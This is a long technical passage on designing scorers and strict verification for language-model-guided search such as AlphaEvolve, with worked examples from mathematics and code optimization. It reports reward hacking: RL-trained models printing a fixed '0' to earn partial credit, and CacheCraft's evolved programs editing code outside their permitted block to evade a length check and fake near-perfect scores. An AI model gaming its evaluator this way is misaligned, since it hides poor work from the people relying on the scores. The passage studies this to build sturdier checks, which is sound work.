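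A lenient scorer can also mislead the search, as when the task is to round a number up to the next power of two. In binary, a power of two has a single 1, so a program that always returns zero has only one wrong bit per test. A program that is correct except that it returns a power of two one step too high has two wrong bits, so it scores worse than the useless program. A task whose result is a single true or false is harder still, because there is no partly correct output to reward.

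### A requirement that ruled out every candidate

AlphaEvolve's users have run into the same difficulty. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) studies a geometric procedure that removes the sharp or self-crossing points of a shape in repeated steps called blow-ups. To prove that the procedure ends, mathematicians look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a rank from a set in which no sequence can decrease forever. AlphaEvolve searched for such functions on a simplified simulation.

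The first scorer required the rank to fall at every step. In this setting the natural measures of complexity often stay level for several steps, or rise, before they fall. The scorer rejected any function that allowed for this, and Bérczi found that the search could make almost no progress. The later scorer required only that the best rank so far improve at least once in every five steps, and it counted violations. AlphaEvolve then found functions with no violations on a set of 71 test shapes, and the rank never stayed level for more than two steps in a row.

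The proof needs only the weaker requirement, because if the ranks are whole numbers, a best rank that keeps improving must eventually reach the bottom. It is uncertain how much the change helped, because Bérczi also narrowed the set of test shapes and revised the measurements available to the function. On an earlier, broader set, the best function found had level stretches of up to 28 steps.

The strict scorer also let exploits through. In the first few runs, some functions used a count of the traces left by earlier blow-ups. That count tracks how many steps have been taken, so a rank based on it can fall at every step without measuring anything about the shape.

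The slip-through rate rises when a scorer adds a requirement that exploits can meet and legitimate candidates can't. In the earlier example with 20 good candidates among 1,000, suppose a stricter scorer passes 30% of the good ones instead of 90%, and 4% of the bad ones instead of 5%. The slip-through rate then rises from 73% to 87%.

### Ablations in language-model search

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much it contributed. Several recent ablations remove graded scoring, but they tend to remove other things with it.

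*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a search that built programs layer by layer, guided by a loss, with one that drew at random, without a score, from the same permitted building blocks. Of the 213 programs from the guided search, 45% were more than 70% accurate on the 109 examples, versus 2% of the random ones. So scoring helps greatly, but the experiment did not include a pass-or-fail score.

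In *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), a small language model writes four GPU kernels at a time, and the evaluator ranks them by correctness, then by whether they compile, then by speed. Removing this step reduced performance by 27 percentage points, more than any other change. Some of that drop must come from no longer having four kernels to choose from.

*CoEvoP&R* (2026), a search for better ways to lay out computer chips, compared its full staged system with two other versions. One selected candidates using only the check that needs the least compute, and the other sent candidates straight to the check that needs the most. Both did worse than the staged system.

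Written feedback can also guide the search. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) used a language model as the judge and passed the judge's written suggestions to the model that revised the programs. When the revising model received only the judge's score, the result on a plotting benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) told the model which parts of a program had changed and which measurements had changed as a result. On ten datasets, it matched a rival method's final score after a median of 31 of the 100 iterations.

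A scorer that returns zero can also return a message such as "fails on lists of length one", which softens the case against strict scores. The message helps the model improve that program, but it doesn't help the search choose which program to improve. *JET* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives an example of a judge that is too harsh. A shopping agent bought the right product in the right color at the right price, but in the wrong size. A judge with a fixed rubric gave it 0.32, and an improved judge gave it 0.83. Both judges found the wrong size, so a model would have learned about the mistake from either. But with a score of 0.32, the search might have discarded the agent's program before the mistake could be corrected.

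### Rejection, penalties and relaxed constraints

Researchers in evolutionary computation have dealt with this choice for decades. They call discarding every candidate that breaks a rule the *death penalty*. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) describes it as the simplest method, but a lengthy one with a high risk of stagnation. The main alternatives keep rule-breaking candidates and differ in how they rank them.

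Five sorting routines are enough to see the differences. Each faces five tests, and faster is better.

| Routine | Tests failed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 ms |
| B | 0 | 14 ms |
| C | 1 | 4 ms |
| D | 1 | 12 ms |
| E | 4 | 1 ms |

| Rule | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Reject any failure | A, B |
| Add 5 ms for each failed test | C, A, B, D, E |
| Correct routines first, then by failures | A, B, then C and D equal, then E |
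| Overlook one failure | C, A, D, B, E |

The second rule is a penalty function, which *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) calls the most common approach. In the table, this rule ranks a wrong routine first because the routine's speed outweighs the penalty. A penalty above 6 ms would put A ahead of C. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) shows mathematically, for a family of test problems, that the best candidate under such a score changes with the size of the penalty.

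The right size for a penalty is hard to guess. In the transaction task, Oved and colleagues found a program that scheduled only one transaction out of 100. With a penalty of 170 points per missing transaction, that program would have scored 4,447, still ahead of the complete schedule's 4,386.

*An Improved Two-Archive Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization* (2021) describes a version of the third rule that ranks candidates that meet the constraints by the objective, and ranks the rest by how badly they miss the constraints. This version has no penalty to tune, and speed can't make up for a failed test.

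The fourth rule relaxes the constraint. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) gives its usual form, in which only the objective counts if both candidates have a total violation below some tolerance. C is wrong but fast, and repairing its one failure may be easier than making A more than twice as fast. A user of this rule has to tighten the tolerance before the search ends, or C will win.

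Several methods change how they treat constraint violations during the run. *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019) mentions penalties that are almost zero at first and rise later. A method in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) first reduces violations while ignoring the objective, then works on both. Starting with low penalties suits problems where good but illegal candidates are easy to repair, while reducing violations first suits problems where legal candidates are rare.

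### Hard gate or soft penalty

Google Cloud advises giving partial credit for passed tests and also making correctness a hard gate. The two are compatible if the partial credit only ranks wrong programs against one another. A user who instead adds the credit to a speed score is applying the second rule in the table above, which ranks a wrong routine first.

One formula lets partial credit steer the search while only fully correct candidates can be selected:

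- If any test fails, the score is the share of tests passed, minus 1.
- If all tests pass, the score is the speed relative to the starting program.

A program that passes four of five tests then scores −0.2, and a correct but very slow one scores just above zero. Georgiev and colleagues used the same idea in a search for large sets of whole numbers up to N in which every pair satisfies a rule. The score was the fraction of the numbers up to N that the set contained, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. Because that fraction is at most 1, any set with a violation scored zero or less, so a positive score guaranteed a valid set. AlphaEvolve easily found the best known construction.

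Ranking every correct program above every wrong one works well until the first correct program appears. After that, a search that draws its parents mainly from the top will build only on correct programs. Ranking this way throughout the search would have handicapped STOKE on its multiplication routine. The fastest version uses a different method from the compiler's, and no series of small edits through correct programs leads from one to the other. STOKE found it by starting from random instructions with correctness as the only goal. It then optimized for speed, and could still pass through wrong programs in that phase. It returned only a program that met the hard constraints, and that strict rule worked well for final selection. An archive that reserves some places for fast, nearly correct programs is a reasonable compromise.

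Some requirements don't need partial credit. In the tiling task from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve's scorer gave an infinite penalty if any two tiles overlapped. For rows and columns with the wrong number of uncovered squares, it added up how far each one was off. Overlaps are easy to avoid from the start, and a count of overlapping tiles means little. Getting every row and column right is the difficult part, so the search needs guidance there.

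A gate may also work better than a score for a requirement that the scorer can't measure reliably. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) used OpenEvolve to look for one-to-one matchings between mathematical objects, with a language model grading part of the result. Nonsensical programs got through when the grade had little weight, but grades that were high by chance disrupted the search when it had a lot. The paper recommends using the language model to filter out programs that cheat and leaving its grade out of the score.

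### When partial credit becomes the target

One objection to partial credit is that the search will stop at candidates that earn it instead of finding full solutions. The best evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning, where the score changes the language model itself.

*Agnostics* (2025) trained a small model to write programs in Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed answer such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a comparable model trained without the partial reward. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write GPU kernels, and rewarding code that compiled or ran similarly led to kernels that compiled but were otherwise wrong. Its final reward scheme gave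 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct kernel and zero for a wrong one.

Rewards of this kind are still in use. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints any output. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. A program that prints "0" for every input scores at least 0.6, while one that passes four of five tests scores 0.92.

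An empty program is less likely to earn credit for passing tests, but that kind of credit may not help either. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward based on the share of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward in controlled experiments. The graded reward gave the model more to learn from, but did not reliably improve its final performance. Solutions that passed some of the tests often pulled the model in conflicting directions rather than consistently towards solutions that passed them all, the same dead end as in the five-fault example.

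These results carry over to search only in part, because training on partial credit makes the model more likely to write "0", whereas a search leaves the model unchanged and can keep a variety of programs. But one trick can still fill the archive, as in the transaction task, and allowing only correct programs to be selected doesn't recover the budget already used on it. The share of tests passed is still a popular guide. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) ranks its candidates mainly by this measure. GenProg used a similar ranking, and deleting code turned out to be the easiest way to pass.

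One precaution that takes little compute is to score a few worthless programs before the search begins: one that prints nothing, one that prints a constant and one that returns its input. If any of them scores higher than a genuine first attempt, the search will probably move towards it. In the sorting example, this check would have immediately exposed the routine that returned an empty list.

### Strict scores that are still graded

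A scorer can reject every false success and still give a slightly better candidate a higher score. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, which is a series of shifts and turns. The scorer started with a shape that filled the corridor, cut away every part that would go outside the corridor along that path, and measured the remaining area.

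A scorer that checks the sofa only at the listed positions would accept a shape that passes through the wall while moving from one to the next. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, explains in a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale* that the actual scorer therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times.

When AlphaEvolve searched for the largest sofa that can be moved around a corner in a corridor, the scorer counted only the part of the sofa proven to fit. Clumsy paths still earned some score, and better paths left larger sofas and scored higher, so the search could always improve step by step. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible shape. In a three-dimensional version, where the corridor turns twice, it found a sofa with a proven volume of at least 1.81. Georgiev and colleagues estimate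 the actual volume at 1.84, so counting only the proven part lowered the score by less than 2%. The proven volume is still larger than the estimated volumes of the two best earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

The scorer did this by trimming a faulty candidate that another scorer might have rejected. The same approach worked in a search for points that avoid forming small triangles inside a region. When AlphaEvolve placed a point outside the region, the scorer moved it to the boundary and continued.

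The other ingredient is one-sided error. The sofa scorer may undervalue a shape but can't overvalue it, so the search can't find false volume. This even made it safe to give AlphaEvolve some control over the scoring. According to neonvagabond.xyz, Tao reports that in problems that required approximating a continuous curve by separate points, AlphaEvolve could choose the number and spacing of the points, as long as the score allowed for the worst error that choice could cause. A coarse choice then lowers the candidate's score. This scoring requires extra computation and is somewhat unfair to candidates whose quality is hard to prove. For the three-dimensional sofa, standard geometry software was too slow and its rounding errors were too hard to control, so the scorer had to break each path into very small movements and track a cloud of points through all of them.

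## Strict verification of the finalists

Every score in the moving sofa search was already a proven lower bound, but most searches end with a ranked archive of candidates whose scores are unproven. The user then has to pick finalists, run the strict check on them, and accept, repair or reject each one.

The strict stage has to verify whatever the user wants from the search. Many AlphaEvolve runs evolve a program that spends a fixed time looking for a mathematical object, such as a graph. If the user only wants the graph, the strict stage can check that the graph has the required property and ignore the program that found it. If the user wants a sorting routine, the strict stage has to verify the routine itself, on inputs that were not used during the search.

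### Choosing the finalists

If any correct candidate will do, the number of finalists depends on the slip-through rate among them. When a share s of finalists fails, and each passes or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n passes is 1 − sⁿ. To make that chance 95%, the user needs:

| Slip-through rate | Finalists needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 73% (the example with 1,000 candidates) | 10 |
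| 93.5% (the Erdős proofs) | 45 |
| 96% (GenProg) | 74 |

Checking finalists one at a time and stopping at the first success takes much less work on average. If 93.5% of finalists fail, it takes an average of about 15 checks.

More finalists help a user who wants the best candidate rather than just a correct one, but the gain from each additional finalist shrinks quickly. In the earlier search of 10,000 candidates, true values and errors were normally distributed with equal spread. Suppose the strict stage measures true value exactly and the user keeps the best finalist.

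| Finalists, from the top of the proxy ranking | Average true value of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

The best candidate in the whole search averages 3.85, so verifying ten finalists recovers about two thirds of the quality lost to noise. Verifying the next 90 adds only about a third as much as verifying the first ten.

Both tables assume that the finalists are independent, but close relatives in an evolutionary archive tend to fail together. At a slip-through rate of 73%, ten independent finalists have a 96% chance of including at least one that passes. That chance falls to 61% if the ten come from only three families, each of which passes or fails as a whole, and to 27% if they are all copies of one program, although strict verification takes the same amount of work in each case.

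It is better to group similar candidates first and send one from each group to strict verification. Comparing the programs' outputs on the same inputs, or tracing their ancestry, works better for grouping than comparing their text, since two programs can differ in every line and still use the same trick. For mathematical objects, the comparison should ignore differences that don't matter, such as the labels on a graph's points. Once a group's representative has passed, the other members are worth checking too, because one of them may be slightly better.

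Sometimes every finalist fails. If they all fail for the same reason, going further down the ranking can help. In the earlier example with 100,000 candidates and about 100 exploits, the exploits filled the top ten, but the best ordinary candidate would typically stand around 45th. A test for that one exploit, applied to the whole archive, would bring it close to the top without 45 strict checks. (Feeding such failures back into the search is a further step, and the next section covers it.)

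If the finalists fail for different reasons, ten failures are weaker evidence of a low pass rate than they seem. A pass rate as high as 26% would produce ten failures in a row one time in twenty. Thirty failures in a row lower that upper limit to about 10%. Some failures are also near misses, which the user may be able to repair, or which may support a slightly weaker claim than the one first tested.

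### A fast checker for the search and a slow one for the theorem

The search for MAX-k-CUT gadgets in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* needed a checker far faster than brute force, which tries every way of dividing a gadget's variables among the k groups. The final gadget for three groups has 14 variables and about 4.8 million possible divisions, and the one for four groups has 19 variables and about 275 billion.

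The researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up the checker. This preliminary search started from a plain brute-force program for solving MAX-k-CUT, and each candidate was a program for the same task. A candidate's score was the largest problem size it could solve in an average of one second. The test problems came from 20 random models with different amounts of built-in structure.

A checker that gives wrong answers can easily be faster than a correct one, so the search could favor wrong checkers. The researchers used two screens. A checker had to give the right answers on the synthetic problems, and a separate language model had to read its code and certify it as correct. Each screen alone let wrong checkers through, but the researchers read the evolved code themselves and found that the two together were enough. This makes sense because the screens miss different errors. A program that is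 correct only on problems like the synthetic ones would pass the tests, but a model reading the code may notice the shortcut. The model may also overlook a small slip that a test would catch.

The final checkers were about 10,000 times faster than brute force at the sizes needed. For three groups, most of the speedup came from running the heavy computation in an optimized numerical library. For four groups, the checker skipped families of divisions as soon as it determined that none would beat the best one found so far.

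Even with the fast checker, verifying one 19-variable gadget took about a second. The search's initial program had 1,000 seconds to alter a gadget at random and keep improvements, enough for roughly a thousand attempts. A brute-force check would have taken nearly three hours by the same estimate, so the program could not have finished even one without the fast checker.

Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) stress in *AI as a research partner* that they verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm, so the theorems don't depend on the evolved checkers. This final check would have caught any gadget that a fast checker had overrated, but it would have missed any good gadget that the search had dropped because a checker underrated it.

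The accepted gadget for four groups proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a division within a factor of 0.987 of the best one. The previous figure was 0.9883, and a lower figure is a stronger result. For three groups the new figure is 0.9649, which improves on the best earlier result from gadgets, 0.9853, but not on the 0.941 that other researchers had reached by a different kind of proof.

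Brute force checks only the gadget, which is a finite structure. A separate "lifting" argument, which the researchers proved by hand, turns the gadget's measured properties into a statement about problems of every size. According to Nagda and colleagues, the theorem depends on both this argument and the verification of the gadget.

For another problem in the same project, the researchers avoided the slow check. They wanted Ramanujan graphs, which resemble random graphs in a precise sense, whose points could be split into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They had each candidate supply both a graph and a split, and scored it by the share of links that crossed the split. Counting links is fast, and the score never exceeds what the best split would achieve. One of the resulting graphs has 124 points and 248 links, 226 of which cross the split. Earlier examples had at most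 12 points. Having candidates supply their own evidence is worth trying whenever checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

### Turning a numerical answer into a proof

Some finalists are not quite valid when the search ends but become valid after a small, careful change. The best documented case concerns ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω steps, and mathematicians have tried for decades to show that ω is small. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

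An existing theorem had reduced the task to a numerical problem, which had nearly seven million parameters in this version. Any parameter values that satisfy the constraints prove a bound, even if better values exist. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searched for good values. Each version of the program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, starting from the best values its parent program had found.

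The main constraint has the form

E + M × Ω ≥ 8 log₂ 7

where Ω is the bound, and the program computes E and M from the parameters. A good search pushes Ω down until the two sides are almost equal. At that point an ordinary rounding error in the computer's arithmetic could make a violated constraint look satisfied.

To rule this out, Dupont and colleagues repaired and checked the final answer in three steps:

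1. They rounded the parameters to exact fractions in a way that kept the conditions on them intact. Probabilities, for instance, must add up to exactly 1.
2. They computed every quantity that depends on the parameters in exact fractions.
3. Logarithms are usually not fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the constraint harder to satisfy.

As an example of the third step, suppose a proof needs 2 × log₂ 3 to be greater than 3.16. Since 3¹² (531,441) is greater than 2¹⁹ (524,288), log₂ 3 must be greater than 19/12. Twice 19/12 is about 3.167, so the inequality holds, and checking it requires only whole-number arithmetic. Rounding log₂ 3 up to 1.6 would have been unsafe, because it would also "prove" the false claim that 2 × log₂ 3 is greater than 3.19.

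One part of E required more than computing a logarithm. It involves the largest possible entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) among all distributions that meet certain conditions. There is no formula for that maximum, but overstating it is safe because doing so can only lower E. The program therefore supplied an approximate solution and a number ε measuring how far that solution was from satisfying the conditions for a true maximum. Dupont and colleagues proved that the true maximum exceeds the entropy of the approximate solution by at most 2ε. An inaccurate solution therefore weakens the final bound slightly but can't make it wrong.

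This kind of repair suits inequalities, where a little slack can absorb the rounding, but an exact equation has no slack. In an earlier AlphaEvolve project, the candidates were recipes for multiplying small matrices with few multiplications, and a recipe was useless unless it reproduced the product exactly. Novikov and colleagues therefore moved the rounding into the search. Their scorer rounded every number in a recipe to the nearest whole or half number before scoring it, and they prompted the language model for programs whose solutions were already close to such numbers. With this approach, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method in use since 1969. The approach works only when good solutions happen to consist of simple numbers.

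Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, used a conventional numerical search on the same problem and reached 2.37115924. The score used during the search could be too high. In three parts of the calculation, E depends on the smallest of three totals, but the search used their average because minimums are awkward to optimize. Totals of 4, 6 and 6 have a higher average than 5, 5 and 5 but a lower minimum, so the search might wrongly rank them higher. Zadeh therefore penalized unequal totals, ran a separate correction to even them out, and chose the final candidate by the true minimum.

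Repair can also weaken a result. Some of Zadeh's parameters were positive factors of very different sizes. Dividing them all by the largest and raising the tiny ones to a fixed minimum would have left a valid proof but could have made the bound much weaker. Zadeh instead divided by the smallest and allowed the numbers to be as long as necessary. The certified value agrees with the optimizer's last estimate to 13 decimal places.

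The checker that certified this value shares no code with the optimizer. To save work, the optimizer stored symmetrical cases only once and used a shortcut to combine six rearranged copies of the construction. The checker writes out every case and adds up all six copies, so a mistake in the shortcut would have made the two results differ. The checker needs only standard Python, and Zadeh published it with the final parameters, so anyone can confirm the bound without repeating the search.

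### From a pattern to a proof

Georgiev and colleagues wanted some constructions to work for infinitely many primes, so the strict check for those had to be a proof. One target was Kakeya sets, which contain a full line in every direction. For a prime number p, the points in these sets have coordinates that run from 0 to p − 1 and then wrap round to 0. The aim is to build a Kakeya set from as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build a Kakeya set for any given p.

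When a program did well on a wide range of primes, the researchers gave it to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, and asked for a formula for the size of the sets, with a proof. They then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. One construction in three dimensions, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, has the formula

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

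For p = 5, Deep Think's formula gives 53 points out of a possible 125, which matches a direct count of the set. A match like this is good evidence because Deep Think derived the formula from the construction instead of fitting it to the counts, but it is not proof. Matches at four primes would have proved the formula if the researchers had already known that the size was a cubic polynomial in p. Without that knowledge, the formula could still fail at some larger prime.

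In one three-dimensional case, another Google system, AlphaProof, also translated Deep Think's argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This was possible only because the argument, though long, was elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed.

In four dimensions neither check worked. The proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. It also gave the size only up to an error term that grows like p^1.5, so there was no exact number to compare with the counts. The researchers had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The deeper results were therefore verified less mechanically, which is probably common, since tools built on existing formulas and libraries can't check results that go beyond them.

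A person can also improve a finalist that isn't worth proving as it stands. For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added an argument based on random choices, and obtained a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best previously known.

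Human review is easier when the finalist is a small change to something people already trust. AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in Google's machine-learning chips without changing its function. A reviewer can compare the new circuit with the old one instead of judging a new design from scratch. By contrast, the 10,000-fold faster MAX-k-CUT checkers worked quite differently from the brute-force program they replaced, and reading them took much more work.

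### Limits of the strict stage

Strict verification can't recover a good candidate that the search rejected or never produced. The matrix-multiplication bounds show how much a search can miss. Both certificates are correct, but their bounds are now far from the best result, which more careful checking of the old constructions would never have produced. In October 2026, OpenAI showed that ω is at most 9/4 (2.25) by an entirely different method that starts from polynomial multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm that reaches the same bound, and in November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

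A second danger is that the strict stage misses the same bad candidates as the cheap one. In the earlier example, the cheap stage passed 18 good and 49 bad candidates out of 1,000. Suppose the strict stage would wrongly pass 1% of all the bad candidates, or about ten. If its errors are independent of the cheap stage's, it passes half a bad candidate on average, and 97% of the accepted candidates are good. But if all ten are among the 49, more than a third of the accepted candidates are bad, even though the strict stage's error rate across all bad candidates is still 1%.

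The evolved MAX-k-CUT checkers could have inherited errors from earlier ones. Brute force was too slow to find the correct answers for the largest synthetic problems, so the researchers took those answers from earlier evolved checkers. If an early checker had made a mistake on some type of large problem, later checkers would have had to repeat the mistake to pass the test, and a correct one would have failed. It therefore mattered that the final check used brute force rather than a better evolved checker.

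Separate code removes only some shared errors. Zadeh's checker would catch a mistake in the optimizer, but both programs rely on the same theorem to get from the parameters to the bound. If that theorem were wrong, the proof of the bound would fail even if every calculation were correct.

The strict stage also can't correct a wrong specification, as the Erdős problems with missing conditions showed. Even a correct formal proof can cover less than the reader assumes. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compares OpenAI's written theorem with the statement it proved in Lean. The written theorem covers calculations that use division, and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for matrices of each size. The Lean statement covers only the exponent, and only for calculations that add, subtract and multiply. The difference matters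 little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division can't lower it when the number system is infinite, but a person still has to notice the difference. OpenAI made this easier by putting the statement in a short, readable file, separate from the proof. A reader can check that file and then rely on a tool that, as Maier explains, confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

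The last limit comes from using the strict stage too often. Suppose it consists of 100 held-out tasks, and 50 candidates would each solve half of all such tasks in the long run. One candidate's score is a fair estimate, give or take 5 points. But the best of the 50 will score about 61% on average, and the extra 11 points are luck. If the user also changes the search in response to each result, the candidates gradually adapt to those particular tasks. Dwork and colleagues studied this problem in 2015, in work on how to reuse held-out data safely.

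A strict check becomes less reliable with repeated use, and this happens faster when it returns more information. Suppose a bad candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and the user learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. The chance that any of 50 bad candidates passes is then at most 5%. Detailed scores weaken the check much faster because the search can use them to raise a candidate's score bit by bit.

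An exact check doesn't become less reliable with repeated use, because its result doesn't depend on a sample. A brute-force check of all 275 billion divisions gives the right answer on the millionth gadget as surely as on the first. The exception is a bug in the checking program, which the search may find if it runs the program often enough, just as it finds flaws in the scorer used during search. A user who needs the strict check during the search should therefore save fresh tasks for the end if the check relies on a sample, or a separately written checker if it is exact.

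## Using strict results to correct the cheap scorer

When the strict stage rejects a finalist, it exposes a flaw in the cheap scorer, which let that candidate through. Unless the user corrects the flaw, the search will keep sending similar candidates to the strict stage. The user can add the failed case to the scorer's tests or write a rule that excludes the whole class of failure. If the scorer is a learned model, the user can also refit it with the new result included.

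### Failures as new test cases

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) described a tool that completes unfinished programs. The programmer writes a sketch, a program with holes in the difficult places, and a slow but plainly correct version of the same routine. One solver fills the holes with values that work on a few stored inputs. A second solver then searches all possible inputs for one that makes the completed program and the slow version give different outputs. If it finds one, the tool adds that input to the stored ones and runs the first solver again. This method became known as *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. The stored inputs act as the quick scorer and the second solver as the strict verifier.

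One of their sketches finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word and returns a word with a single 1 in that position, so that 0011 gives 0100. The sketch is

~(x + a) & (x + b)

where a and b are the holes, ~ flips every bit, and & keeps a 1 only where both sides have one. With four-bit words there are 256 ways to fill the holes and 16 possible inputs. A run could go like this:

| Stored inputs | Programs that fit them | Program tried | Input on which it fails |
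|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 27 | a = 2, b = 1 | 0001 |
| 0000, 0001 | 9 | a = 4, b = 1 | 0011 |
| 0000, 0001, 0011 | 3 | a = 8, b = 1 | 0111 |
| 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 | 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | None |

Four of the 16 inputs are enough to identify the correct program, because each new input rules out a program that passed all the earlier ones.

The choice of counterexample affects the speed. If the second solver had returned 0111 in the first round, which also defeats the first program, only five programs would have remained instead of nine. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked whether the choice also affects which problems the method can solve. They found that always returning the smallest counterexample has no effect on this, but limiting each counterexample by the examples already used lets the method solve some problems that it otherwise couldn't and prevents it from solving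 others that it could.

In *Program sketching* (2012), Solar-Lezama explains why a few inputs usually suffice. A routine that removes an item from a linked list can go wrong at the head, at the tail or when the list has only one item, and a program that handles those cases and the ordinary one is probably right everywhere. A line fitted to the test problems predicts about nine rounds for a sketch with 2¹⁰⁰ distinct completions. The worst case was a sketch that adds two four-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table the method has to fill in. Each counterexample determined only one entry, so the method needed one round per input.

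Unlike a solver, a language model doesn't guarantee that its next program will pass every stored test, so the search stage has to run those tests on every child. Passing the new test also has to be a condition for becoming a finalist, because averaging it into the score can hide a failure. In the sorting example, the bubble sort with one sweep too few fails on the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1. If that list is only added to the average as an eleventh item, a routine that fails on it but sorts the other ten still scores 0.987, well above the gate of 0.9.

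*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) adapts the method to coding agents and includes a safeguard against this mistake. Each accepted counterexample records both a rule that later repairs must preserve and a known bad repair that the gate must reject. Running the short bubble sort through the updated gate would have exposed the averaging problem at once.

*LLM2Cert* (2026) gives some idea of how much this kind of feedback helps a language model. The model proposes certificates, mathematical objects that prove a property of a system, and an automated solver returns counterexamples to the wrong ones. The full framework verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 when the model made a single proposal. But it also repaired failed Lean proofs and tried new candidates, so counterexamples account for only part of the gain. A version that used the solver's counterexamples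 without Lean verified only 57.

### Failures as new rules

A test case covers one input. If a failed candidate broke a condition that every legitimate candidate must meet, the user can write that condition into the evaluator and cover all inputs at once. CacheCraft's output contract became stricter in this way.

Two CacheCraft runs produced programs that scored 95.6 on the full RULER benchmark when set to discard 88% of the language model's memory. The model scored 95.7 with its whole memory. Poudel and colleagues thought the scores were suspiciously close, checked which tokens the programs kept, and found that they kept all of them. Both programs contained the edit described earlier, which removed the few characters that truncated the list.

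The researchers restored the missing characters and made every stage of the cascade check the length. The two programs then scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best policy from CacheCraft's main run. The exploit had given a mediocre program and a very poor one the same near-perfect score, so the search could not rank them.

The exploit came back in a longer run. The researchers had redesigned the starting program to put the code that cuts the list outside the block marked as editable, but OpenEvolve did not enforce that boundary. At step 1,073, the best program was a legitimate one that scored 90.7 on the larger sample. By step 1,264, an edit had reached the code outside the block and removed the same characters. The resulting program scored 95.6, and the search did not keep the legitimate one. Poudel and colleagues trace both incidents to a length rule that the evaluator did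 not enforce.

A new rule also has to apply to the candidates already in the archive. Otherwise, a candidate that exploited the old scorer keeps its score and continues to be used as a parent.

At CacheCraft, people had to notice the failure and write the rule. *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026) describes a search that automated much of this work while translating two functions of Geant4, a particle-physics simulator, into code for graphics processors. When a candidate fails, the system records a certificate that lists the choices that conflicted, the requirement they violated, and the evidence. It checks the restriction this implies before enforcing it. When a later proposal repeats the conflict, the controlling program either rejects it or repairs the conflicting part and keeps the other edits. The idea comes from solvers for logic problems, which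 record a new constraint each time their choices lead to a contradiction.

The restriction has to be enforceable because a language model that reads about an error in its prompt may still repeat it. Jha and colleagues compared the search with and without certificates, using the same correctness checks. The comparison covered only the settings used to run the code:

| | Without certificates | With certificates |
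|---|---|---|
| Proposals that pass the required checks | 55% | 90% |
| Proposals that pass and raise speed by over 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Proposals that pass and raise speed by over 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Best speed gain on withheld inputs | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Cost of language-model calls | $0.0535 | $0.0782 |

Certificates prevented many failed proposals but barely improved the best result. They lowered the cost per passing proposal by 10.7%. For a user who wants only gains above 20%, the cost per useful proposal was about 25% higher, calculated from the same figures. The experiment was probably small. Jha and colleagues don't give the number of proposals, but every share is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 proposals in each group. In that case, the rise from 55% to 90% would be a difference of seven proposals.

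### How often to consult the true function

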